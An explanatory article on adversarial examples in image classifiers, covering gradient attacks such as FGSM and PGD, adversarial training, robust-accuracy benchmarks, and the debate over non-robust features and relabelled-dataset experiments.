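# Non-robust features and perceptually aligned gradients in adversarially trained models

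## Adversarial examples, input gradients and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while people still see the original class. Most research uses photographs and image classifiers, where a change too faint to notice can move a network from a correct answer to a confident wrong one. Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that networks learn non-robust features in ordinary training. These are patterns that predict the label, but people cannot see them and a small change can reverse them. Developers train robust models to keep their predictions under such changes. The derivative of a robust model's output with respect to the image often shows shapes that people recognise, which researchers call a perceptually aligned gradient.

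### One gradient, two uses

An image classifier turns pixel values into a choice among classes. Each image in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, whose computations depend on adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. The last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier predicts the most probable class.

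The loss measures how badly the network did on an image x whose correct label is y. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 means a loss of 4.6. Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small. It computes ∂L/∂θ, the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, averages it over a batch of images, and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction:

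θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

The number η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

The same calculation also yields derivatives with respect to the pixels. Hold the weights fixed, treat the image as the thing that varies, and the result is the input gradient, g = ∂L/∂x, with one entry for each of the 3,072 pixel values. For a small change δ to the image, the loss is approximately

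L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g · δ

A large positive entry in the input gradient g means that increasing the corresponding pixel value would raise the loss. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights against their gradient, while an attacker keeps the trained weights fixed and raises the loss on one image by changing its pixels in the direction of g.

### Norms and budgets

An attack is not very informative if it visibly turns a dog into a cat, so researchers cap the size of the change. This cap is called the perturbation budget ε, and it is measured with a norm, a rule for measuring size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

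*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives 8/255 in the L-infinity norm as the most common budget for CIFAR-10. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides by 255 before the network receives it. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets each value change by up to 8 brightness levels, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values in the image can change by that much at once. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255.

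The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows an attacker to change every value in the image by about 2.3 levels or a single value by 127. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times that budget, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. Both norms only approximate what people would regard as the same picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the L-infinity norm in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* but called for better measures of perceptual similarity.

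### From the discovery to projected gradient descent

Christian Szegedy and colleagues brought adversarial examples to wide attention in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that imperceptible changes to an input could make accurate networks fail. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this weakness to networks behaving almost linearly over short distances.

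If the approximation above holds, the most damaging change within an L-infinity budget moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient entry's sign. Each of these moves has a small effect on the loss, but the effects all add up. If the 3,072 entries of g have the same magnitude, the aligned change raises the loss about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as much as a random pattern of equally large changes typically shifts it, because random effects mostly cancel. This is why a network can classify an image correctly despite visible noise and still fail on a fainter perturbation that an attacker has computed from the network's gradient.

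Goodfellow's group turned the idea into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which replaces x with x + ε · sign(g). Mądry and colleagues trained a network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and FGSM with a large ε of 0.3 cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

One step is a crude search, however, since the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

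1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image x.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region. For L-infinity this means clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and return the final image.

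For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and shrinks any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε. To make the model predict a particular wrong class, the attacker steps in the direction that lowers the loss for that class. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2 brightness levels each, with a budget of 8 levels. The steps could cover 14 levels, so the perturbation often has to be projected back to within the budget.

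PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but had very similar heights, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. This empirical argument does not rule out rare, much higher peaks that such a search misses.

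### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training objective. Standard training minimises the average loss on images as they are. Mądry and colleagues minimised the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images that the attack produces. Each training step runs PGD on a fresh batch, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights with the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images. With a 7-step attack, this takes roughly eight times the computation of standard training.

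Such an update might not reduce the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, shows that it does reduce this loss for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Neural networks meet neither condition, so the evidence is again experimental. Mądry and colleagues observed that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

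Goodfellow's group had earlier used adversarial training with FGSM examples, but Mądry and colleagues found that when the allowed perturbations were large, networks trained this way overfit to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and gained no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered. Small networks trained on PGD examples learned to predict the same class for every input, even where standard training gave an accurate classifier. This suggests that a decision boundary that keeps a distance from every image is more complicated than one that only separates the images.

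Their large CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unmodified images with standard training. Many other defences of the period failed against attacks designed for them, but adversarial training largely withstood them. Bunzel (2026) describes it in *VanillaBench* as the most widely studied and benchmarked family of defences.

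### What robust accuracy measures

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly at every point within the budget. Nobody can check every point, so evaluators run the strongest attacks they have and count the images on which all of them fail. A better attack might succeed on some of those images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

The 2017 CIFAR-10 network's measured accuracy fell as attacks improved, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose standard test is AutoAttack, now lists a model from the same paper at 44.04%. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, three of which use gradients and one of which only queries the model's outputs. The choice of attack affects some models more than others. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned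 categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for four robust ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images. Switching from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered the weakest model's score from 46.5% to 42.2%, but the strongest model's only from 63.9% to 62.3%.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modified the leading CIFAR-10 model to ignore small deviations of its internal activations from their averages, and reported a rise in robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. This change also blocks the gradient that attacks depend on. A later attack used a substitute gradient for the blocked step and reduced the modified model's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's 73.71%.

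A few models come with mathematical proofs that they are robust on individual images, which give a lower bound on robust accuracy. One small CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But it classifies only 44.73% of unmodified images correctly, and the strongest models have no such proofs.

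Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who created *RobustBench*, publish all the results below for publicly downloadable models, except the last row. That row comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a much larger network on web-scale data. Clean accuracy means accuracy on unmodified images.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
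|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Standard model | 94.78% | 0.00% | Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Best robust model | 93.68% | 73.71% | Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Best robust model | 95.54% | 84.97% | Croce and colleagues |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Standard model (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% | Croce and colleagues |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Best on the leaderboard | 78.62% | 59.68% | Croce and colleagues |
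| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Larger model, web-scale data | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

The zero entries mean that an attacker can make a standard model misclassify essentially every test image with changes that people barely notice. Adversarial training makes these attacks much less successful, but the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack, even though its training included 300 million synthetic images.

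The clean-accuracy column understates how much accuracy robust models lose, because the best ones are larger than the standard models beside them and often use more data. Bunzel compared robust and standard models of the same architecture and found that the robust ones had lower clean accuracy, by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (L-infinity) and 8.5 on ImageNet. Making a network withstand attacks evidently removes something that helps it classify ordinary images.

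### Two observations to explain

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial perturbations look meaningless to people but contain information about the classes that other networks can learn. They perturbed training images so that a standard model assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled the images with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked as cats. A new network trained on it still classified unmodified test images with good accuracy.

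The other observation is that a robust model's input gradient, displayed as an image, tends to trace the object, while a standard model's mostly looks like static. Adversarial training doesn't directly optimize for this, since its objective includes only the loss within the budget. The pattern is regular enough to rank models by robustness. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) scored 38 models, without attacking them, on how well the strong parts of their gradients coincide with the edges in an image. The score matched attack-based tests on which model was more robust for about 84% of model pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement fell substantially when they shuffled the gradient's entries across the image, so the information about robustness lies in where the gradient is strong.

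## What makes a feature useful, robust or non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes an image x and returns one number. It could measure how furry the animal in a photograph is, or it could add up a faint pattern of pixel values that nobody would notice. Their definition doesn't depend on human perception because they attribute adversarial examples to patterns that people cannot see. The definitions below are for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1.

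### Usefulness with and without an attacker

Ilyas and colleagues first put all features on the same scale, by shifting and stretching each one so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data distribution. Without this step, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as informative. A feature is then ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature's sign agrees with the label, so the average is high for a feature that is usually positive in the positive class and negative in the negative class. If both classes are equally common, the average is the correlation between the feature and the label, so it cannot exceed 1. A feature with a negative average becomes useful if its sign is switched.

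The second definition adds an attacker, who may change each image by any perturbation δ within the budget ε. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

The attacker knows the label and picks the most damaging perturbation for each image separately. The left-hand side is the feature's robust usefulness. A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero but fails this second condition for every γ ≥ 0. Its robust usefulness is negative, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

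Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the norm and the perturbation budget. The same feature can be robust at 2/255 and non-robust at 8/255. A feature whose usefulness falls from 0.9 to 0.01 under attack still counts as robust. With more than two classes, a perturbation can also redirect a feature to a particular wrong class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) includes this in its definition, which calls a feature for one class non-robust if a perturbation makes it correlate with another class instead.

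### Why standard training treats both kinds alike

A classifier in this framework adds up features with weights w and a constant b, and predicts the sign of the total:

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

Deep networks fit this description if the features are the outputs of the next-to-last layer, because the last layer only computes weighted sums. The simplest loss for such a classifier is the negative of the average agreement between the label and the total, and it splits into one term per feature:

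loss = −E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ] = −b · E[y] − Σ w_f · E[ y · f(x) ]

The loss depends on each feature only through its usefulness. Two features with a usefulness of 0.5 lower the loss equally, even if one measures furriness and the other is a pattern that a change of one brightness level would reverse. More data would not change this, because the formula for the loss does not include perturbations.

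Adversarial training minimizes the loss under worst-case perturbations. For a classifier with a single feature, a positive weight w and b = 0, this loss is −w times the feature's robust usefulness. If the feature is non-robust, the loss is positive and grows with the weight, so training pushes the weight towards zero. The case of several features is more complicated because the attacker has to choose one perturbation for all of them, and the perturbation that most damages one feature may leave another intact. Adversarial training therefore discourages non-robust combinations of features, which is slightly different from removing non-robust features one by one.

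### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

The distinction goes back to a toy problem that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, made simple enough to work out by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of d + 1 numbers:

- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Tsipras and colleagues use p = 0.95 as their example.
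- The weak features x₂ to x_{d+1} are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.02y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

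An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.04, or 2η, can subtract 0.04y from every weak feature. This moves the mean of their average from 0.02y to −0.02y and reduces accuracy to 2.3%. The shift is small compared with the noise in each weak feature, which has a standard deviation of 1, and a shift of 0.04 cannot change the sign of the strong feature.

A classifier that optimally combines all the features is correct on about 99.2% of unperturbed inputs and about 10% after the same attack. The toy problem also suggests why adversarial examples transfer. Any accurate classifier trained on another sample from this distribution will rely on the same weak features, so the same perturbation will fool it.

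Tsipras and colleagues proved that when η is at least 4/√d (0.04 in this example), a support vector machine, which is a type of linear classifier, reaches more than 99% accuracy with standard training, but less than 1% under an attack of size 2η. They also proved that with adversarial training, it puts no weight on the weak features and has an accuracy of p with or without the attack.

### The theorem and what it assumes

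Their main theorem covers every possible classifier. If a classifier is wrong on at most a fraction e of unperturbed inputs, its robust accuracy against an L-infinity budget of at least 2η is at most

e · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the bound is 19e. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

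The proof uses the fact that the attack gives the weak features of a class +1 input exactly the distribution they have in unperturbed class −1 inputs. Common class +1 inputs, whose strong feature is correct, therefore have the same distribution after the attack as the rare, unperturbed class −1 inputs whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with very high standard accuracy must get most of those rare inputs right by relying on the weak features over the strong one, so it misclassifies the attacked common inputs. Rare inputs make up only a fraction 1 − p of the data, so an overall error of e allows an error rate of at most e / (1 − p) among them, which gives the bound its denominator.

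The theorem holds for any model, however complex, and for unlimited training data, but it assumes a particular kind of distribution. The strong feature must sometimes be wrong, because the bound disappears at p = 1. All other information about the class must lie in features whose two class means are close enough for the attacker to shift a feature from one to the other.

Photographs may differ from the toy distribution, in which normally distributed noise can bring inputs from the two classes arbitrarily close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L-infinity distance between images of different classes in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair of training images differs by 0.212 in at least one colour value, nearly seven times the usual budget of 8/255. The classes in all four datasets were more than twice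 the budget apart, except for a handful of duplicates and very noisy images in two of them. If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image is perfectly accurate. No perturbation smaller than r can fool it, because the perturbed image is still closer to its own class than to any other.

Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was correct on 99.8% of unmodified training images but only 83.5% of test images, a much wider gap than the standard network's. However, their existence proof requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, while their measurements cover only the images in the datasets. The proof also gives no method for training a classifier that avoids the trade-off.

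*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) also supports the view that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle. It proves a result for two-class problems with no restriction on the form of the classifier. Under regularity conditions on the data, the decision boundary of the most robust classifier lies within a distance proportional to √ε of the most accurate boundary, or to ε if that boundary is smooth enough. The paper contrasts this with trade-offs for simple families of classifiers and counts the toy problem among these, although the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is not limited to any family. The new result does not apply to the toy problem because its strong feature takes only two values, which violates the regularity conditions. It is also unclear how much the guarantee matters for images, because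 the constant in front of ε can grow in proportion to the number of input values, and even a small shift of the boundary may change the classification of many images.

Results from trained networks are compatible with either account. When Tsipras and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against L-infinity budgets of 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels, accuracy on unmodified images fell from the standard network's 92.2% to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%, respectively. A larger budget makes more features non-robust, which would explain the decline, but so would training methods that generalise worse as the attack gets stronger. On MNIST, adversarial training improved accuracy when there was very little training data.

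The definitions do not depend on who is right about this. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a dataset can have useful non-robust features and still allow a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, which standard training fails to find.

### A formula for linear features

For features that are weighted sums of pixel values, robust usefulness has an exact formula. Gabriel Goh, then at OpenAI, derived it in a comment on the paper for the online journal *Distill*, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). Let a be the list of weights and let every input value have mean zero. The normalised feature is

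f(x) = a · x / ‖a‖_Σ

where ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of a · x over the data. Because f is linear, f(x + δ) = f(x) + f(δ), and the attacker's contribution separates from the image:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] = E[ y · f(x) ] + E[ min y · (a · δ) ] / ‖a‖_Σ

An attacker who can use δ can also use −δ, so the label makes no difference to how much damage is possible. The lowest value that a · δ can take within the budget is −ε‖a‖\*, where ‖a‖\* is called the dual norm. It is the sum of the absolute weights for an L-infinity budget, and the ordinary Euclidean length of a for an L2 budget. The result is

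robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ

The ratio compares how far an attacker can push the weighted sum with how much the sum varies naturally from image to image. For the average of the weak features in the toy problem, each weight is 1/10,000 and the weights add up to 1. The standard deviation of the average over both classes is 0.0224, so the ratio is about 45. The average's usefulness of 0.89 falls to zero at a budget of 0.02 and to −0.89 at 0.04. The strong feature has a ratio of 1, and its usefulness of 0.90 stays positive at any budget below 0.90.

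Multiplying the formula by ‖a‖_Σ shows that a single pixel is robust only if the average of its value times the label exceeds ε. Tsipras and colleagues had reached the same threshold by a rougher argument and checked it on linear classifiers that separate handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the perturbation budget.

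Goh then looked for useful non-robust features in real images, using the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He considered the singular vectors of the data, which are the independent patterns along which the images vary. None was both useful and non-robust, because the fine-grained patterns that an attacker could easily change also did little to predict the class. He therefore had to construct such features. One way was to add up all the patterns below a certain level of robustness, each with the sign that agrees with the label. The sum was useful and non-robust, like the average in the toy problem.

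### A robust feature mixed with noise

Goh's other construction mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture is a problem for the definition because it satisfies every condition for a useful non-robust feature.

The toy problem can illustrate this with one extra input, z, which has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to the label. Dividing z by 0.01 puts it on the same scale as the strong feature x₁, and adding the two gives x₁ + z/0.01, which is still useful because it contains x₁. But an attacker with a budget of 0.04 can move z by four standard deviations, which is enough to outweigh x₁. The table gives the results for all four features, with z drawn from a normal distribution.

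| Feature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack (ε = 0.04) | Usefulness | Robust usefulness (ε = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 50.8% | 49.2% | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Average of 10,000 weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| Strong feature x₁ | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Mixture of x₁ and z | 80.7% | 0.1% | 0.64 | −2.22 |

By these numbers, the mixture is the most fragile feature in the table, but all its information about the label comes from x₁, whose sign the attacker cannot change. The definition puts it in the same category as the average of the weak features, although in that average the attacker reverses the information that makes the feature useful.

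Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that their experiments rule the mixture out, even though their definition does not. They use D_det, the version of their relabelled training set in which a fixed rule determines the new label from the true class. If the attack had worked by changing mixtures, it would have moved only the useless part. The robust part would still indicate the original class, so a network trained on D_det would learn to associate it with the wrong label and do badly on ordinary test images, which did not happen. Goh agrees that the experiment separates the two cases, but adds that nobody has a concise definition that does.

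### Whether every dataset has non-robust features

In a note to *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), another comment in the same discussion, Preetum Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every distribution has non-robust features under it. He argues that for every robust feature f, there is a non-robust feature f′ that agrees with f on all the data.

It is easy to build a useful but non-robust feature from any useful feature f. Let f′ equal f when every colour value is a whole brightness level, as in an image file, and −f otherwise. The two features are identical on every image file, so they are equally useful, but an attacker can reverse f′ by changing one pixel by half a level. The definition permits this because it counts any function from images to numbers as a feature, however artificial. If every dataset is guaranteed to have a non-robust feature, the existence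 of one cannot explain why networks trained on a particular dataset are vulnerable.

The reply to Goh does not answer this. D_det contains only perturbed images, and f′ equals −f on images with fractional brightness levels. With two classes and swapped labels, both functions therefore fit the training set equally well, but a network that learned f′ would succeed on ordinary images and one that learned −f would fail. Good test accuracy thus rules out artificial features like f′ only if networks do not learn such functions. That assumption is very plausible, but it is about networks rather than the data, and Nakkiran had objected that the definition depends on which family of functions one considers.

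In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answer Nakkiran's other arguments but not this one. They do call a more precise framework an important direction for future work, and they acknowledge that only certain architectures may be able to learn the features behind adversarial examples. The objection does not refute their experimental claim, which is narrower than the definition. They claim that the perturbations found by standard attacks contain patterns that real networks can learn and that help them classify ordinary images, a result that no definition guarantees.

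The obvious way to exclude f′ is to allow fewer functions, but this can also exclude useful features. A reviewer whose comments NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper gives an example. If points of one class lie on a circle and points of the other lie on a larger circle around it, neither coordinate correlates with the class, but the distance from the centre identifies it perfectly. Allowing only raw pixel values as features would miss such combinations.

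Later definitions fall in between. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) counts only the units in a network's next-to-last layer as features. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, use the definite list of functions that make up the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how a network learns. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, require a feature to correlate with the data distribution. This alone would not exclude f′, but they also check whether a perturbation changes the predictions of separately trained copies of the network. All three approaches exclude functions that no network would learn, and they make what counts as a feature depend partly on the network.

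## Whether a network can learn from adversarial perturbations alone

An experiment can avoid the problems with the definition by showing that real perturbations contain useful information. A perturbation that only exploits a quirk of one network has no information about the classes, so a second network could not learn to recognise ordinary images from it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with their relabelled training sets.

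### Building the two training sets

The experiment has six steps:

1. Train a standard model on the original training set. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image x, whose correct label is y.
3. Run PGD on the image with t as the target class.
4. Save the perturbed image with the label t and discard y.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the saved images, using standard training.
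6. Test the new network on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the attack took 100 steps within the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues also used an L2 budget of 3 on restricted ImageNet, a set of animal photographs from ImageNet in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

D_rand and D_det differ only in step 2. For D_rand, the target is a random class. For D_det, it is the next class in the list, so with the classes numbered from 0 to 9

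t = (y + 1) mod 10

In the usual order of the CIFAR-10 classes, every dog gets the label "frog", every frog gets "horse", and every truck, the last class, gets "aeroplane". About nine in ten labels in D_rand, and all of those in D_det, look wrong to a person.

### Why the fixed rule makes a harder test

In D_rand, the visible shape of a dog is almost useless for predicting the label, because photographs of dogs get all ten labels equally often. Only the perturbation reliably predicts the label, so a network must use it to achieve a low loss on new images from D_rand.

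In D_det, every photograph of a dog has the label "frog", so the shape of a dog predicts the label perfectly. The new network can therefore fit its training set either by learning that dog shapes mean "frog" or by learning each class's non-robust features from the perturbations. Nothing in the training set favours the second way, and the shapes are much larger than the perturbations.

The two solutions give different predictions on ordinary test images. An unmodified photograph of a dog has both the shape and the non-robust features of a dog. A network that learned from shapes will classify it as a frog, while one that learned from perturbations will classify it correctly, because its training images included photographs of deer that had the non-robust features of dogs and that D_det labels "dog". Relying on robust features therefore leads to an accuracy near zero, well below the 10% that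 guessing would give.

### What the new networks learned

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2026. The table shows accuracy on unmodified test images from both studies.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, 2026 replication | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

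Crawford and colleagues almost matched the original D_rand result. Their D_det figure is ten points below the original, but still far above what a network relying on shapes could reach. The D_det result therefore seems real, though its size depends on the details of training.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected in the same way as the original. Accuracy was 55% for D_rand and 44% for D_det, so the networks had learned more than the peculiarities of one heavily used test set.

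The restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the classes differ greatly in size. Of the 203 ImageNet classes that it combines, 118 are dog breeds. If the test set has the same proportions, always answering "dog" would give 58% accuracy, not far below the 64.4% for D_det. However, the new network could not have learned to always answer "dog" from its training labels, because the fixed rule gives that label only to insects, which make up about a tenth of the images.

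Ilyas and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 test set to find out whether the D_det network had learned from the shapes or the perturbations. It gave the correct class, as the perturbations would have taught it to do, for 43.7% of the images. For 16.2%, it gave the next class in the list, as the shapes would have taught it to do. The network had therefore learned something from both, but more from the perturbations.

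They then rebuilt both datasets with perturbations from a robust model. Small perturbations rarely change such a model's predictions, so the new perturbations should contain few non-robust features. A network trained on this version of D_det gave the correct class for only 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. The images and the labelling rule were the same, so the difference must come from the perturbations.

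Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, later tested more kinds of images and attacks. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and included an L0 attack, which may change only a few pixels but can change them a lot. Their random targets always differed from the true class, so no training image kept its correct label.

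| Attack and choice of target | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, random | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| L2, fixed rule | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| L-infinity, random | 89.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| L-infinity, fixed rule | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |
| L0, random | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| L0, fixed rule | 0.71% | 1.31% | 16.8% |

The CIFAR-10 results agree well with the original ones and are stronger for L-infinity perturbations. On the two greyscale datasets, the fixed rule gives much lower accuracy, and with the L0 attack almost every prediction is wrong, as would happen if the network had learned from the shapes. Networks can thus learn from many kinds of perturbation, but whether they rely more on perturbations than on visible shapes depends on the dataset and the attack.

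### Success across architectures tracks transfer

If perturbations contain useful features, the experiment should work best for networks that tend to use the same features as the attacked model. Ilyas and colleagues checked this with five architectures, meaning different designs for the layers of a network. They took two measurements for each one:

- its accuracy on ordinary test images after training on the D_det images made for the ResNet-50
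- how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled a standard model with this architecture

Architectures that learned more from D_det were also more vulnerable to transferred attacks. The same pattern appeared when a transfer counted as successful only if the second model predicted the attacker's target class. This test is stricter because a perturbation can make the second model misclassify an image without making it predict the target class.

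The result fits the explanation that the toy problem suggested, that adversarial examples transfer because separately trained networks rely on the same non-robust features. A new network also learned almost nothing from adversarial examples that Nakkiran designed not to transfer, which fits the trend. But five architectures are a small sample, and the pattern does not explain why some of them resemble the ResNet-50 more than others do.

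### Robust features can leak into the perturbations

The experiment would mean much less if the perturbations taught the new network robust features. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that this can happen in D_rand. An attacker cannot reverse a robust feature within the perturbation budget but can shift it slightly towards the target class. If every perturbation does this, the feature becomes weakly correlated with the new labels.

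Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature f that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. This feature is clearly robust. Code the target t as 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". With random targets, the average of t · f(x) is zero before the attack, and the perturbations raise it:

E[ t · f(x + δ) ] = 0 + 0.1 = 0.1

A correlation this small can have a large effect. A linear classifier trained on this feature gives it a positive weight, because f is slightly higher on average when the label is "cat". It then classifies every ordinary cat and dog correctly, although it has learned only a robust feature. With the fixed rule, every cat has the label "dog" and every dog has the label "cat", so t = −y and

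E[ t · f(x + δ) ] = −1 + 0.1 = −0.9

The feature still strongly predicts the wrong class, so leakage cannot explain success on D_det. Engstrom and colleagues say this was one of the main reasons for creating the dataset.

Goh measured the leakage on CIFAR-10. He trained a robust linear model and used its outputs, ten weighted sums of the pixel values (one for each class), as his robust features. He then trained a linear classifier on these features alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images after training on D_rand and 6.81% after training on D_det. He concluded that at least 23.5 points of the D_rand accuracy can come from robust features and found no evidence of leakage in D_det.

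Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% is the D_rand accuracy on restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 accuracy is 63.3%, so robust features could account for over a third of it. Random guessing gives 10%, however, which leaves 13.5 points that the classifier must have learned. Goh also certified his features as robust for an L2 budget of 0.25, half the budget of the attacks that produced the datasets, so some might not be robust at 0.5.

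Neither point changes the conclusion. Goh calls his estimate a weak lower bound because a deep network could use robust features that a linear model cannot compute. The control experiment with perturbations from a robust model also suggests leakage, since a network trained on that version of D_rand reached 25.2% accuracy. D_det is safer to rely on because robust features reduce accuracy there.

### Learning from a trained model's mistakes

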